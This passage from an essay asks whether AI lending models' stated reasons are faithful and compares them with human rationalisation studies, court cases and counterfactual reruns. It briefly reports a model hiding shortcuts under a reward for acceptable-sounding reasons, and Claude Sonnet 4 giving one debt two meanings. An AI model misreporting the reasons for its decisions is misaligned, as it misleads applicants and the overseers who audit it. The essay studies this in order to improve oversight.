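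One small run doesn't show how strong this effect would be in a lending model, and the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts at the end of the run. But the result suggests that a rule rewarding acceptable-sounding reasons could be risky. A regulator could reduce the risk by scoring the model's decisions when someone changes the file, and by asking banks to keep the written reasoning out of training so that it stays useful as evidence.

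### People misreport their reasons too

Bank employees also write refusal letters, and usually nobody reruns their decisions to check the reasons they give. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent people are. In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill rejects the argument that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers and that it is therefore a mistake to worry that it should be more transparent.

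Psychologists have gathered a good deal of evidence on how well people know their own reasons. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when the researchers suggested it.

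Petter Johansson and colleagues showed in 2005 that people will explain choices they never made. Participants looked at pairs of photographs and pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter sometimes used a card trick to hand them the other photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they often explained the supposed choice without hesitation, and some cited details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

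People may have no real reason to report for a trivial decision such as choosing stockings or faces. Hiring is closer to lending. In experiments that Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen published in 2005, participants assessed a man or a woman for the job of police chief. Some candidates had street experience and others formal education. Participants tended to decide that the job required whichever background the man had, rather than rate the men as better qualified. Claude Sonnet 4 similarly gave the same debt two different meanings. The discrimination disappeared when participants had to commit to their criteria before learning the candidate's sex.

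The best-known evidence about real officials is a 2011 study by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso of 1,112 parole rulings by eight judges in Israel. Judges ruled in favour of about 65% of prisoners at the start of a session. The rate fell to nearly zero by the end and returned to about 65% after a meal break. Many people concluded that judges refuse parole because they are hungry or tired, a reason no judge would give in a ruling.

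The method has serious problems. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard pointed out that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually came last before a break, and they were much less likely to succeed whatever the time of day. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after controlling for legal representation. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner offered another explanation. Favourable rulings take longer, so if judges avoid starting a long case shortly before a break, the last cases will mostly be quick refusals even if hunger has no effect. His simulations suggested that this could produce a good part of the drop.

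The parole study is therefore weak evidence that judges hide their real reasons or don't know them. The experiments are stronger evidence that people often cannot report what influenced them. But they don't show that people are as opaque as a large network in every respect, or how often trained officials misreport their reasons in real cases.

### Questioning an official and rerunning a model

Even if people and models are equally opaque, it may be reasonable to want more transparency from a model. If a bank can easily learn more about its model than about its employees, its ignorance about the employees doesn't justify failing to examine the model. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh also defend a higher standard of transparency for algorithms in some situations.

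Others would say that officials offer more than the experiments suggest, because an applicant's lawyer can question a loan officer, who has to answer on the spot and may contradict an earlier statement. Questioning works well against someone who is hiding the real reason, but less well against someone who sincerely believes a false one, as the people in the photograph experiment seem to have done. A language model will also answer questions, but when someone asks why it refused the loan yesterday, it produces a new text from the file and yesterday's letter. It may have no more access to the cause of the refusal than any other reader of the letter.

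The reasons officials give also constrain their later decisions. A loan officer who refused one person for having only two years in their job will find it awkward to approve the next person with two years, and a colleague or an appeal body can notice the inconsistency. A model has no access to its earlier decisions unless the bank supplies them. But the bank can store every decision with its stated reason and search for contradictions more thoroughly than most offices do for their staff.

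Officials can lose their jobs or reputations over a bad decision, and a judge may face an appeal. This gives them a motive to think before they refuse someone. A model has nothing comparable to lose, so the institution has to answer for the model's decisions. That seems acceptable as long as a named person has the duty and the power to correct them. Otherwise each employee can blame the model, and the applicant is worse off than with an unhelpful loan officer.

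None of these safeguards reliably reveals an improper reason. In 1987, prosecutors in Georgia removed every Black candidate from the jury for the murder trial of Timothy Foster, a Black man. They gave reasons that did not mention race, and the trial court accepted them. The prosecutors said one 34-year-old woman was too close in age to Foster, who was 19, although they had accepted several white candidates about her age or younger, including one who was 21. Foster's lawyers later obtained the prosecutors' notes, with the Black candidates' names marked. The prosecutors had been available for questioning from the beginning, but it was 2016 before the US Supreme Court found that race had been a substantial motive.

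Those prosecutors could not have chosen the jury again with one candidate's race changed and no memory of the first attempt. The closest equivalent for people is to send similar applications to many decision-makers. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs. CVs with names common among white Americans received about 50% more replies than similar ones with names common among Black Americans. This is strong evidence about employers as a group, but it can't show whether a particular employer rejected a particular applicant because of their name.

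A model can be run repeatedly on the same case, with and without a particular fact. Suppose the bank's model draws its tokens at random, so that its answer can vary. The bank runs the applicant's file 1,000 times and gets 700 refusals. It then removes the leave, closes the gap between the employment dates, runs the file another 1,000 times and gets 300. The difference of 40 percentage points is far too large to be chance, so the applicant now knows that the leave made refusal more likely. Nobody could establish this kind of effect for a parole judge. If researchers could have judges decide the same case before and after lunch, the dispute over the Israeli study would end quickly.

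Being able to rerun a model with changed facts helps only if somebody does it. The bank has to keep the exact version of the model and its settings, which may be difficult if a supplier replaces the model every few months. Someone has to suspect the fact that influenced the decision, and the bank has to let the applicant or an independent reviewer choose what to change. If the bank refuses all this, its model is hard to question and nobody reruns it, which makes it worse than a human official. If the bank allows reruns, the model may well be easier to hold to account than the official.

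### When a reason that wasn't the real one is good enough

Lee, who supplied much of the argument that networks cannot be explained, also warned about demanding explanations from them. People are good at constructing reasons for decisions they made by intuition. If the law demands rational explanations from AI, engineers will build systems that are even better than people at constructing such reasons. Such a system could draw on far more precedents than any person and defend any decision with arguments that are very hard to refute.

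Today's language models could send an applicant with no lawyer ten pages of accurate citations in support of a refusal. One defence is to ask the same system for the best argument for granting the loan. If that argument is just as good, the original letter is weak evidence of which decision was right. If the system can't find a decent argument for lending after several attempts, the refusal looks better. But this tests only whether the refusal is defensible, and a system could perfectly defend a refusal that it would never have proposed without the parental leave.

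Whether that matters depends mainly on how much choice the rules allow. If the bank refuses everyone below 50 points, an applicant with 47 would not have got the loan with an unbiased model either, even if this one proposed the refusal because of the leave. Similarly, a judge who dislikes a claimant may still be right to dismiss a claim that arrived after the deadline. In such cases the stated reason is good enough if the institution applies the rule to everyone.

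If the bank may decide either way at 47 points, a letter that cites only the score is a poor justification, because something else made the difference. Vague standards such as "reliable borrower" or "suitable candidate" create the same problem, since a decision-maker can redefine them to fit the person, as participants in the police chief experiment did. In both cases, a sound-looking reason can easily hide an improper one. The bank can make this harder by fixing its criteria and how much each counts before anyone sees the file.

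American constitutional law offers a useful way to frame the question. In *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977), a school board had declined to renew a teacher's contract, partly because he had told a radio station about a memo on teachers' dress, which was protected speech. He had also made obscene gestures at pupils. The Supreme Court held that once the teacher had shown that his speech was a motivating factor, the board could still win by proving that it would have made the same decision without the speech.

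A school board can support such a claim only with indirect evidence, such as how it treated other teachers. A bank that has saved its model can rerun the file repeatedly with the leave removed. If the model still refuses at the same rate, the leave probably made no difference, and the bank can defend its stated reason on the merits. If most of the refusals become approvals, and no fixed rule required a refusal, the letter left out the reason that mattered.

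Even if an invented reason passed this test, a lender could not lawfully give it in the notice of refusal, because European and American rules require the reasons that actually affected the decision. A bank that finds a better argument after the decision can use it to defend the refusal on appeal, but it should tell the applicant that the argument is new.
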